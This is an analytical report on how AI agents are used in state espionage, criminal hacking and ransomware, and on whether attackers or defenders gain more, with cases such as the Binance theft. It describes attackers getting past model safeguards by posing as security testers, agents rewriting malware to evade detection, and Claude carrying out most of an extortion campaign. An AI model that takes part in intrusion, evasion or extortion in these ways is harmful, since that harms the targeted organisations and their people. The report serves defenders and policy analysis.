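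TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said Chinese hackers choose DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has very weak safeguards against hacking. TeamT5's researchers had seen no incident involving Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, and think it costs too much for hackers to run. American models remain popular with hackers who can get around their safeguards. A group called Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company and then used Claude Code to move around inside its network, posing as an engineer running security tests.

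CyCraft, another security firm, found a small Chinese company that sells hacking software. It had about ten employees, charged between 300,000 and 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) for its product, and sold to at least four hacking groups. During an attack on a Western think tank, the company's staff asked ChatGPT for help building a tool to decrypt Signal messages copied from one of the think tank's employees. One customer's activity overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, a group that the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

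### What people had already built

Large-scale hacking predates the use of AI. On 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized the internet domains behind QScan and QTRouter, two Chinese hacking platforms whose operators had been active since 2018. An FBI affidavit traces the platforms to a contractor group called QTFY, which works for the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company. Its customers included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army.

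QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected them automatically. QTRouter then passed the hackers' traffic through those devices, so an attack from China seemed to come from another country, or even the victim's own area. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* reports that the group exploited devices in more than 130 countries. The group's targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy and the US Senate.

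QTFY also kept a database of nearly a decade of internet scans, according to Uren (2026) in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*. When a new vulnerability became public, it could look up who had the affected software instead of searching from scratch.

So China's spies could do reconnaissance on an industrial scale years before they had useful AI agents. But a scanner like QScan only checks systems for weaknesses that its programmers have described, and a person must work out what to do inside an unfamiliar network. In Taiwan, agents did much of that work. They researched each system, chose a route and tried another if the first failed. If AI changes the scale of state espionage, it will probably be at this stage, where a shortage of skilled people has limited what states could do. A group with QTFY's database and capable agents could follow up many more of the openings it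 already knows about.

QScan and QTRouter depended on domains hard-coded into them, so a court order for those domains disabled both tools. This weakness may be less common in future, because an agent system that anyone can assemble from public parts has no central point to disable. Even against conventional tools, takedowns have had limited effect. Uren notes that a network related to one the US disrupted in late 2023 has since more than doubled in size.

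### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The most detailed Russian case comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard. Western governments say Midnight Blizzard is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service and blame it for the SolarWinds campaign.

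Most of the group's targets were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and it was particularly interested in military drones. It copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. The hackers then spent several days taking the kit apart, and learned about the maker's suppliers and an unannounced product. They also took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi so they could reach guests' devices. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

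AI agents helped at every stage, from building target lists to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also watched for security products that detected the group's malware, and rewrote it until those products no longer caught it. Defenders have long relied on forcing attackers to spend time and money replacing exposed tools. Anthropic says this rewriting could, "at least in theory", make replacement almost free, but it doesn't say how often it kept the group ahead of defenders.

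People still made each targeting decision and improved the agents' instructions when they fell short. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step of the operations behind some of the most serious breaches in its report, so the degree of automation doesn't reliably indicate how much harm an operation causes.

The evidence is better than in the 2025 case because Anthropic published indicators of compromise this time, and it notes that Microsoft had separately described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July. The number of victims is less clear. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that the group had only scouted or planned to attack.

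Google said in November 2025 that it had seen Russian military hackers use AI to write malware scripts aimed at Ukrainian organisations, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025).

The public examples from Iran and North Korea are much more modest. The Iranian state-backed group APT42 used generative AI to search for official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. North Korea's hackers are better known for theft, but one group, UNC2970, used Google's Gemini to gather intelligence on its targets, as Security Affairs' *Google* reports. Both tasks are preparation for an intrusion, and the groups could have done some of this work with an ordinary search engine.

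In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. The published Iranian and North Korean espionage cases don't yet show this shift, though it may be true of attackers as a whole. According to SecurityWeek, Google has seen a Chinese group experimenting with AI tools to automate the break-in and the work that follows.

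### Do open-weight models hide the attacker?

Anthropic found GTG-1002 because the hackers' requests passed through its servers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider would have seen those requests. In *Dark models* (2026), Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that this makes attacks with Chinese AI harder to trace and stop. Lee gives the example of Taiwan, where Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used.

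The argument also applies to hackers who use DeepSeek's own online service. The company can see their requests, but Lee complains that Chinese providers do not report misuse. A record of those requests may exist, and the Chinese authorities might be able to obtain it even if Taiwan cannot.

Knowing which model a hacker used does not reveal who the hacker is. Even if Dream had proved that the Taiwan agents ran on DeepSeek, investigators would still not know who was directing them, because anyone can download that model. Investigators were also attributing intrusions long before AI companies had records to share. The FBI traced internet addresses from a 2019 attack on NASA to locations and email accounts in China. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher at Lumen, an American network company, had followed QTFY's activity for more than 18 months.

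AI agents can also leave more evidence than people do, because they write down their plans and results as they work. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an autonomous campaign by a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the agent exposed its own files to the internet by opening a file server in its home directory. Nothing published links that hacker to a state, but a state's AI agents could make the same mistake.

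| Operation | How it came to light | Public evidence of a link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic saw misuse of Claude | Anthropic's attribution, with little explanation |
| Taiwan intrusion | Dream found the agents' files, and Taiwan says its own monitors detected the attack | Simplified Chinese and the choice of target |
| Chinese hacking-software business | CyCraft found screenshots on a public drive | One customer's activity overlaps with Mustang Panda's |
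| GTG-20006 | Anthropic saw misuse of Claude | Russian-speaking operator, targets and methods |
| QTFY | The FBI and Lumen tracked its network | FBI affidavit naming the company and its customers |

An AI company was the source in only two of these five cases, and the strongest attribution, that of QTFY, did not rely on one. This counts against Lee's argument, but less than it seems to, because exposed operations over-represent careless hackers. The five cases cannot show how many careful groups have used open-weight models undetected.

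Lee's argument is stronger on stopping attacks, because a provider can intervene during an operation, as Anthropic did in 2025. An archive found afterwards does not help people whose records have already been taken. Even commercial models do not guarantee this protection, because hackers can use stolen access keys, which make their activity look like the legitimate owner's.

AI does more to weaken some of the other clues investigators use. Clumsy grammar used to give away foreign phishing emails, but chatbots can fix it. Malware that agents keep rewriting is harder to match with a group's earlier code, and groups that build on the same public agent programs will look more alike. Skill was also a clue, because only well-funded teams could run a complex campaign, but Anthropic now considers skill unreliable as a clue.

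Anthropic's report describes a Chinese-speaking group it calls GTG-10007. The group targeted about fifty organisations, scouted foreign government networks and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month, which would once have suggested an intelligence agency. Two of its members were undergraduates in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says some of its collection matched state intelligence priorities, but it names no government sponsor. The group also concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign spying operation.

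The clues that AI affects least are the servers an attacker rents, the choice of victims, the destination of the stolen data and the money. Contractors make even these harder to interpret, since one company may work for several agencies and for private customers. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Cyber menu 2025* observes that recent attributions have focused less on a single hacking group and more on the Chinese companies that make attacks possible. QTFY is one example. The FBI could name the company and its main government customers, which is more useful for sanctions or criminal charges than knowing which AI model its staff preferred.

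### Whose operations become public

Nearly everyone who reported these cases has something to sell. Dream, whose founders include former Austrian chancellor Sebastian Kurz, works for governments and critical infrastructure operators, so its message that governments "simply aren't ready" is also a sales pitch. TeamT5, CyCraft, Google and Palo Alto Networks sell security products or services. A story about Claude hacking governments embarrasses Anthropic but also advertises what Claude can do. The Justice Department isn't selling anything, but it wants credit for its takedowns. These interests give the sources a reason to prefer words like "first" and "autonomous" to duller descriptions. They don't make the findings false, and a company with paying customers also has reason to avoid an embarrassing mistake.

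AI companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it found, not typical misuse. Of 832 accounts in Anthropic's misuse data, 67.3 per cent used AI to write malware and only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network they had broken into, according to Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm. The dramatic cases are therefore a small part of the misuse Anthropic sees. Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that more skilled hackers may go elsewhere to avoid being watched.

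The largest gap in these reports is on the Western side. None describes an American, British or Israeli operation, although US agencies have access to Mythos. Western security companies sell to Western governments and have little reason to expose their operations. Those governments can also run models on closed networks, where no outside provider would see the requests, so Lee's point about invisible attackers applies to them at least as well as to China. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to which country uses AI most for espionage. A count of them would put China far ahead and the United States at zero.

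## What has AI changed for criminal groups and their ties to states?

AI has made criminal hacking faster and cheaper, and one person can now do work that used to take a small team. Criminals still make their money by locking files, threatening to publish stolen data and emptying cryptocurrency accounts. In the largest known cryptocurrency theft, which cost the exchange Binance about $6.3 billion in October 2026, a fake job interview mattered more than AI, and the only AI tool known to have been involved was Binance's own.

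### How a ransomware business divides its work

A ransomware attack usually involves several businesses. A developer writes the program that locks the files, and runs a website for negotiating with victims and publishing the data of those who refuse to pay. Affiliates, who are more like franchisees than employees, rent the program and carry out the intrusions. Some of them buy access to a network from an access broker, who breaks into networks and sells the access. Launderers turn the ransom, normally in cryptocurrency, into money the gang can spend.

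LockBit was the most active ransomware operation in the world for several years. In May 2024 the US Justice Department charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, with running it. Prosecutors said that affiliates kept 80 per cent of each ransom and Khoroshev took 20 per cent. The group had attacked more than 2,500 victims and collected at least $500 million, so his share came to at least $100 million. Affiliates do most of the work, so they have the most to gain from AI that reduces it.

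Instead of locking files, some gangs now copy them and threaten to publish them, which is called data extortion. This doesn't require a locking program, but somebody has to read the stolen files to find what the victim would pay to keep private.

### Which jobs have become cheaper

AI's clearest saving for criminal groups is in writing phishing emails. In 2024 Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Generic emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click. Emails that human experts had tailored to each person got 54 per cent, as did emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. With only about 25 people in each group, the equal rates could be due to chance. But a gang that can get anywhere near an expert's results for a few pence an email has no reason to send generic ones.

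In August 2025, Anthropic described an early case of AI doing several of the jobs at once. A criminal had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude searched for targets, collected passwords and helped to break in. It then chose which data to take, read the victims' financial records to work out what they could afford, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The case shows how much labour AI saved the criminal, but Anthropic did not say how much the victims paid in total, so it is unclear how well the scheme worked.

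Malware has become easier to build too. The same Anthropic report described someone who sold ransomware kits to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written the encryption code without Claude. Claude helped the seller more than the buyers, because basic malware was already cheap. In 2022 the security company BlackBerry found DarkCrystal RAT, a program for controlling other people's computers, on sale at about $6 for two months.

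AI saves criminal groups less on negotiation. EclecticIQ, a Dutch security company, reported in July 2025 that a new ransomware operation called Global Group offered its affiliates a chatbot to bargain with victims, so that affiliates who spoke no English could take part. It is not known whether a chatbot gets higher ransoms than a person.

Using AI to find software flaws could bring the biggest change for criminal groups, although most criminals have managed well with old flaws. The AI-built zero-day exploit that Google caught in 2026 is a sign that some want new ones too. Criminals will also have many more new patches to study. Martin reports that Richard Horne of the NCSC said the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.

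AI also helps attackers work faster. In *AI & Law*, the South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) recounts a case that Google published in September 2026. An intruder who had broken into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Lee's summary doesn't identify the intruder, who may not have been an ordinary criminal.

AI tools do not guarantee criminal groups a higher income. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransomware payments fell 35 per cent, from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024, while AI tools were spreading. Police disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, and more victims were refusing to pay. AI reduces the work needed before a ransom demand, but a victim with good backups can still refuse to pay.

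### New criminals, or busier ones?

Both happen, but there is better public evidence for the first. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, who had no background in IT, of making ransomware with the help of chatbots. Police reported no damage from it. Hayashi had ransomware but no way into anyone's network, which suggests that writing malware was never the main obstacle for amateurs.

In February 2026, Amazon's security team described a more successful amateur. A Russian-speaking criminal, or possibly a small group, had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon judged the attacker's skill to be limited. The break-ins relied on weak passwords and on login pages that owners had left open to the internet, and when the attacker met a better-defended system, they usually gave up and tried another. AI helped the attacker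 reach a very large number of targets but did little to help them get past stronger defenses, and that reach is enough to hurt many small companies.

The evidence that AI helps skilled criminals comes more from what officials see across many attacks. In its 2024 review, the NCSC wrote that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks. It also warned that the barrier to entry was falling, but attributed this to the spread of advanced intrusion tools in general. In November 2026, it reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. AI again seems to have helped attackers do more of what they could already do, because the tools did nothing that a typical attacker could not.

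Attacks that use AI are hard to count because a skilled criminal's use of it may leave no trace in the victim's network. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper from MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security, claimed that AI was behind 80 per cent of the ransomware attacks it examined. Security researchers strongly criticised its evidence, and MIT withdrew the paper. The individual cases that are known probably over-represent beginners, who are easier to catch.

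On balance, AI seems so far to have helped experienced hackers more than beginners. Beginners will presumably be able to do more as capable models get cheaper. Even then, an affiliate might keep paying LockBit's successors their 20 per cent, because a gang also supplies a name that victims recognise and a record of unlocking files for victims who pay.

### Four ties between gangs and governments

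A government can simply leave its criminals alone, as in the case of Khoroshev, LockBit's alleged leader. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, and LockBit was back online within a week of the police operation against it in February 2024. This does not prove that anyone in Moscow approved of LockBit, but a gang can thrive when its government ignores it.

Governments also hire criminals. In 2017 the US charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing two criminal hackers to steal data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers, Karim Baratov, pleaded guilty to breaking into email accounts for the FSB. The other, Alexsey Belan, allegedly also used his access for personal profit, searching Yahoo users' messages for credit card and gift card numbers.

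Buying from criminals requires less trust. Google's threat researchers reported in February 2025 that Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, used malware from criminal markets, including the $6 DarkCrystal RAT. Bought tools are useful to states because many criminals also use them, so a victim who finds one has no particular reason to suspect a state.

Finally, a state can do the stealing itself, as North Korea does. *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that outside experts see cryptocurrency theft as a growing source of foreign currency for the country's economy and nuclear programme. In December 2022, South Korea's spy agency estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen about $1.1 billion in five years. If the FBI is right that they also hacked Binance, they stole nearly six times that amount in one day.

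AI might weaken some of these ties. An intelligence service that can get an AI agent to write its malware has less need to buy malware or hire a criminal hacker like Belan. But criminals also provide deniability and a way to launder money, and a better model does not replace either.

### The Binance theft

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, published its account of the theft on 3 November 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the thieves spent five months working on employees' computers before they took anything.

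In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) adds that he was trying to install a popular AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advert and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, which engineers use to install other software. Any popular program would have worked as bait, though some headlines blamed AI-assisted programming. Binance spotted the infection, replaced the computer and reset his passwords, but by then the attackers knew his role and who his colleagues were.

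In September, one colleague who was looking for a new job received a message on a recruitment site from a supposed project director at a company that did not exist. He went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the "chief executive", and the fraudsters shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win his trust. Then they asked him to download a coding test containing malware, which replaced one of his development tools with a version the attackers controlled.

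On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets. In four minutes they drained 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five "hot" wallets, which stay connected to the internet, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. Binance said no private keys had leaked.

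Binance first blamed a single engineer's laptop but later found other points of entry. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers' software had destroyed itself and its traces as it went. The exchange reopened for deposits and withdrawals on 1 November. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026) reports that Binance said it held enough of the stolen currencies to cover 90 per cent of the loss and promised to reimburse customers in full.

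The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft within two days. It named TraderTraitor, the group it also holds responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from the crypto company KelpDAO in April 2026. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation "a trite provocation". Several cryptocurrency experts had already said the theft looked North Korean. The FBI's attribution is more credible than North Korea's bare denial, but no court has tested it.

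Elliptic, another firm that traces cryptocurrency, counted about 40,000 laundering transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, moving through 12,000 wallets takes about three and a half days, so the laundering had hardly paused since the theft. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought the launderers were probably using ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent.

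The people supervising it may not have been North Korean. Michael Barnhart, who tracks the country's hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers carry the risk that somebody freezes the money. So although North Korea steals for itself, it still depends on criminals to cash out.

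By 3 November, the authorities and the industry had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total. *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026) puts the amount frozen by US authorities at more than $2.7 billion on 12 November. Freezing money is much easier than getting it back. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) describes $28 million, less than half of one per cent of the total stolen, as the first major recovery, more than a month after the theft. Even if Binance gets back everything frozen, the thieves will have kept over $3.4 billion, more than twice what they took from Bybit.

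Chainalysis says North Korea is responsible for almost 90 per cent of this year's losses from cryptocurrency hacks, and that the average loss per North Korean attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. That rise isn't evidence of an effect from AI, because a single $6.3 billion theft can greatly increase the average.

### Did the thieves need AI?

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new thing about the Binance hack was that the victim had AI. The rest was familiar, and "none of it required a model," Segal said. It involved a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission.

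Others suspect that AI did more. Lee Kwang-wook concedes that nobody has confirmed the attackers used AI but thinks it likely, because they got into one of the world's best exchanges. This argument is weak because the same group had robbed Bybit when AI agents were far less capable. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that AI was helping attackers and that the industry was suffering three or four hacks a day (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Zhao has an obvious interest in making the theft sound like an industry-wide problem. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, predicts that AI will soon "turbocharge" such thefts, which could be true even if Segal is right about this one.

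Segal has good reason to say that the theft did not require AI, but the thieves may still have used it. Binance called the deception in the fake interviews more advanced than anything it had seen, and Landymore wonders whether AI produced the photos and videos. There is no evidence that it did, and there may never be any, because the attackers' software deleted many of its own traces.

The hijacked tool matters more for future attacks. Companies give internal AI tools access to their systems, and an intruder who gets into an employee's computer may be able to use that access. The intruder's requests look like normal work to the company's other systems. Segal says only that the tool was "part of reaching" the two developers' computers, so it might have saved the thieves weeks or a few minutes. Lee advises giving such tools narrow permissions, such as letting them read records but not change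 them.

Segal also points to a weakness in reporting. An employee who suspects that a job interview was a trap has to admit to job hunting, possibly on a company laptop, to report it. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance. Companies could promise in advance, at no cost, not to punish such reports, but almost none have.

### Why British counts point in two directions

Britain publishes unusually detailed figures on serious attacks. In April 2026 Horne said that the NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, according to Reuters' *UK must brace for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says*. He said that most of the gravest attacks now came "directly or indirectly" from states, including China, Iran and Russia, but that criminal threats such as ransomware remained the most common risk to organisations.

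| What the figure counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses hit by ransomware (government survey estimate) | A year, from the 2025 survey | About 19,000 |
| Reports to the NCSC | September 2024 to August 2025 | 1,727 |
| Incidents that needed the NCSC's help | September 2024 to August 2025 | 429 |
| Nationally significant incidents | September 2024 to August 2025 | 204 |
| Incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers | Year to May 2026 | More than 200, about 75 per cent with suspected links to states |

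The three middle rows come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike*, which also gives the previous year's figure of 89 nationally significant incidents. The last row comes from a lecture by Horne, summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The 204 and the "more than 200" count different things, so the 75 per cent applies only to infrastructure.

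Most crimes are excluded well before the last row of the table. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that an incident is nationally significant if it causes sustained disruption to essential services or affects national security. A foreign spy who secretly reads a ministry's email can meet that test without damaging any systems, while a gang that bankrupts a small manufacturer usually can't. Criminals do sometimes cause damage on a national scale, as in the ransomware attack on the retailer Marks and Spencer, which cost the company an estimated £300 million or more.

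Both of Horne's statements can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose that criminals carry out 1,000 attacks, of which 1 per cent are serious, and states carry out 50, of which 60 per cent are serious. That makes 10 serious attacks by criminals and 30 by states, so states are behind 75 per cent of the serious attacks but less than 5 per cent of all attacks. Now suppose that AI lets criminals carry out twice as many attacks without making them more skilled, so that 20 are serious. The states' share of serious attacks falls to 60 per cent, although the states are doing the same as before. A falling share would therefore not mean that the threat from states had eased.

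Horne's figures also depend on how "indirectly" is defined. A Russian gang might count as criminal if the government merely tolerates it, but as state-linked if an FSB officer has hired it. Horne expects the distinction to matter even less in a crisis. He said that if Britain were in or near a conflict, politically motivated hackers could cause as much disruption as a major ransomware attack, and paying them would not bring the systems back.

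## Who gains most: attackers or defenders, leading states or followers?

AI will probably help attackers more than defenders for the next few years, because attackers can use a newly found flaw at once, while defenders have to repair it on every affected machine. In the longer run, defenders who repair flaws quickly have a good chance of gaining more than attackers. The leading countries' advantage in models is brief, because models that anyone can download trail the best American ones at hacking by only about four to seven months. A large spy agency has other advantages that last longer.

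### What happens when both sides search harder

The offence-defence balance compares how much attackers and defenders must each invest to win. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the idea from military studies into cybersecurity, where Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

An invented example shows how. A program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search it separately with equally good tools, and each side finds a share *s* of the flaws. Defenders fix all the ones they find, so on average attackers are left with

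usable flaws = 100 × *s* × (1 − *s*)

If attackers and defenders each find 10 per cent of 100 flaws, attackers have 9 they can use. At 50 per cent they have 25, but at 90 per cent they have 9 again, because defenders have already fixed most of what attackers find.

All this depends on defenders fixing what they find. If they fix only a fraction *f* of it, the last term becomes (1 − *fs*), and when *f* is a half or less, every improvement in the tools helps attackers. Real companies are close to that threshold. *Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026) cites a 2025 report that large businesses leave open an average of 45 per cent of the vulnerabilities discovered in a year. If defenders fix the other 55 per cent, attackers' usable flaws rise to about 45 as the tools improve, and stay there. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly objects that the academic work's conclusions matter in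 practice only if companies invest in defence.

### The case for attackers

Defenders have to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose that, in the example above, each side finds 99 per cent of the flaws and defenders fix every one they find. Attackers still have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw that the defenders missed.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) collects three more arguments from earlier work. Repairs are expensive and slow, particularly in places like hospitals. Attackers can use a tool that usually fails, because they can run it again. Defenders have to keep their services running, so they can't rush out a patch that might break something.

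Some systems are so old that nobody writes patches for them any more. A British government review cited by Vickers found that "legacy" technology made up an average of 28 per cent of central government systems in 2024, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. The share ranged from 10 to 50 per cent in NHS trusts and from 10 to 70 per cent in police forces. If AI finds a flaw in software that nobody maintains, the owner can only replace the system or cut it off from the network.

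Finding more flaws can also overwhelm the people who fix them. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, a backlog of reports forced the cURL project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, to end its rewards for people who report flaws. Meanwhile, AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used applications, according to the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

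### The case for defenders

Software makers have advantages that no attacker can match. They have the source code, can search it for flaws before release, and can fix any flaw they find in every future copy. Joyce Hakmeh, of the British think tank Chatham House, told Vickers that if AI makes secure software cheap to produce, "that starts changing the equation quite considerably".

Richard Horne of the NCSC takes a similar view. In an April 2026 speech, reported in ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously*, he said there was an opportunity for AI to be "a net positive for cyber defence" if we "embrace it, secure it and shape it". He also wrote, in an article summarised in Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, that the long-run benefit depends on technology suppliers using the tools.

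Some defenders have begun searching for flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An NCSC director said in a talk that British government teams are using frontier models to find flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months" to uncover, according to *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026). The Glasswing figure counts flaws found, and the example above shows why the number fixed matters more.

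AI can write the fixes too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that in DARPA's contest one system found 77 per cent of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 per cent. It patched about four in five of the flaws it found, well above the half that defenders need in the example. But a hospital still has to install a patch, and the contest did not test that.

Mythos Preview showed exceptional skill with source code, so defenders who have the code do have an advantage, but it may be smaller than it sounds. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by XBOW, which sells automated hacking tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attacked web applications better without their source code than the older GPT-5 did with it. Being able to try things on the live system helped more than reading the code.

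Defenders also benefit, at least for now, because attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, as the NCSC observed in March 2026 (cited in *Sovereign by necessity?*).

*Cybersecurity AI* tested the two sides directly, in contests where AI agents attacked one another's systems while protecting their own. When a defence counted only if it kept the service running, attackers' and defenders' success rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This is good evidence against the idea that attackers must always win, but weak evidence that the sides are equal, because a modest set of contests can miss a real difference. The contests also leave out the delays that defenders face in practice, such as a hospital taking two months to install a patch.

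### Can patches arrive in time?

A simple curve shows what attackers gain from speed. Suppose that the share of systems still unpatched *t* days after a patch comes out is

e^(−*t*/τ)

where τ is the average number of days a system takes to get the patch. With τ at 30, an exploit that is ready after 30 days meets 37 per cent of systems still exposed. If AI gets the exploit ready in one day, it meets 97 per cent. Cutting τ to 10 days still leaves 90 per cent exposed on day one.

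| Average patching time (τ) | Exposed on day 1 | Exposed on day 7 | Exposed on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| 30 days | 97% | 79% | 37% |
| 32 days | 97% | 80% | 39% |
| 43 days | 98% | 85% | 50% |

To bring exposure on day one down to half, the average time to patch would have to be about a day and a half. Phones and browsers that update themselves might be patched that quickly, but factory systems won't be.

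Faster patching still helps if attackers can't hit everyone at once. With an exploit ready on day one, the average system stays exposed for another 29 days when τ is 30, but only 9 days when τ is 10. That reduction eliminates more than two-thirds of the opportunities for a gang that breaks into companies one at a time, but very few for a gang with enough AI agents to attack every exposed system on the first day. AI therefore reduces the benefit of fast patching by increasing the number of intrusions an attacker can run in parallel.

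The last two rows of the table use real averages. The Center for Internet Security, citing the American telecoms company Verizon's annual study of breaches, reports that the average time to fully resolve a critical vulnerability rose from 32 days to 43. Over the same period, the number of critical vulnerabilities facing the typical organisation rose by roughly 50 per cent. On the curve, the longer resolution time raises exposure on day 30 from 39 to 50 per cent.

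The curve is too favourable to defenders because it assumes that everyone eventually patches. A company that discovered flaws at a steady rate and fixed them in 30 days on average would have only about 8 per cent of a year's flaws still open at the end of that year. Vickers cites 45 per cent. Some of those are surely minor flaws that companies chose not to fix, but many systems must be waiting far longer for patches than the averages suggest.

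Exploitation has also become faster. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, measures the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives this average as 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attackers, on average, exploited the flaw before the patch came out. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes that this now happens routinely.

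That average covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. A few old zero-days can also pull it down. Nearly all of the fall came before 2025, while AI agents were still poor hackers, so AI didn't start the trend.

Verizon's study provides similar evidence. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the study's 19 years. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos existed. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to organisations' failure to keep up with patching than to AI, although they expect new models to make it worse.

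### Attacking before the update ships

Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's open source code before users receive them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether an AI model could exploit the flaws during that gap. The model was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it had up to 48 hours per attempt and only information that was public at the time. It built working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, the fastest in 12 hours. Users would have exposed files on their computers just by visiting a web page.

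Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and experiments. If an attacker spread that preparation over a year of weekly releases, each version would cost about $3,000. The same budget produced no success against Google Chrome, which Ament and colleagues treat as weak evidence of safety, since a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

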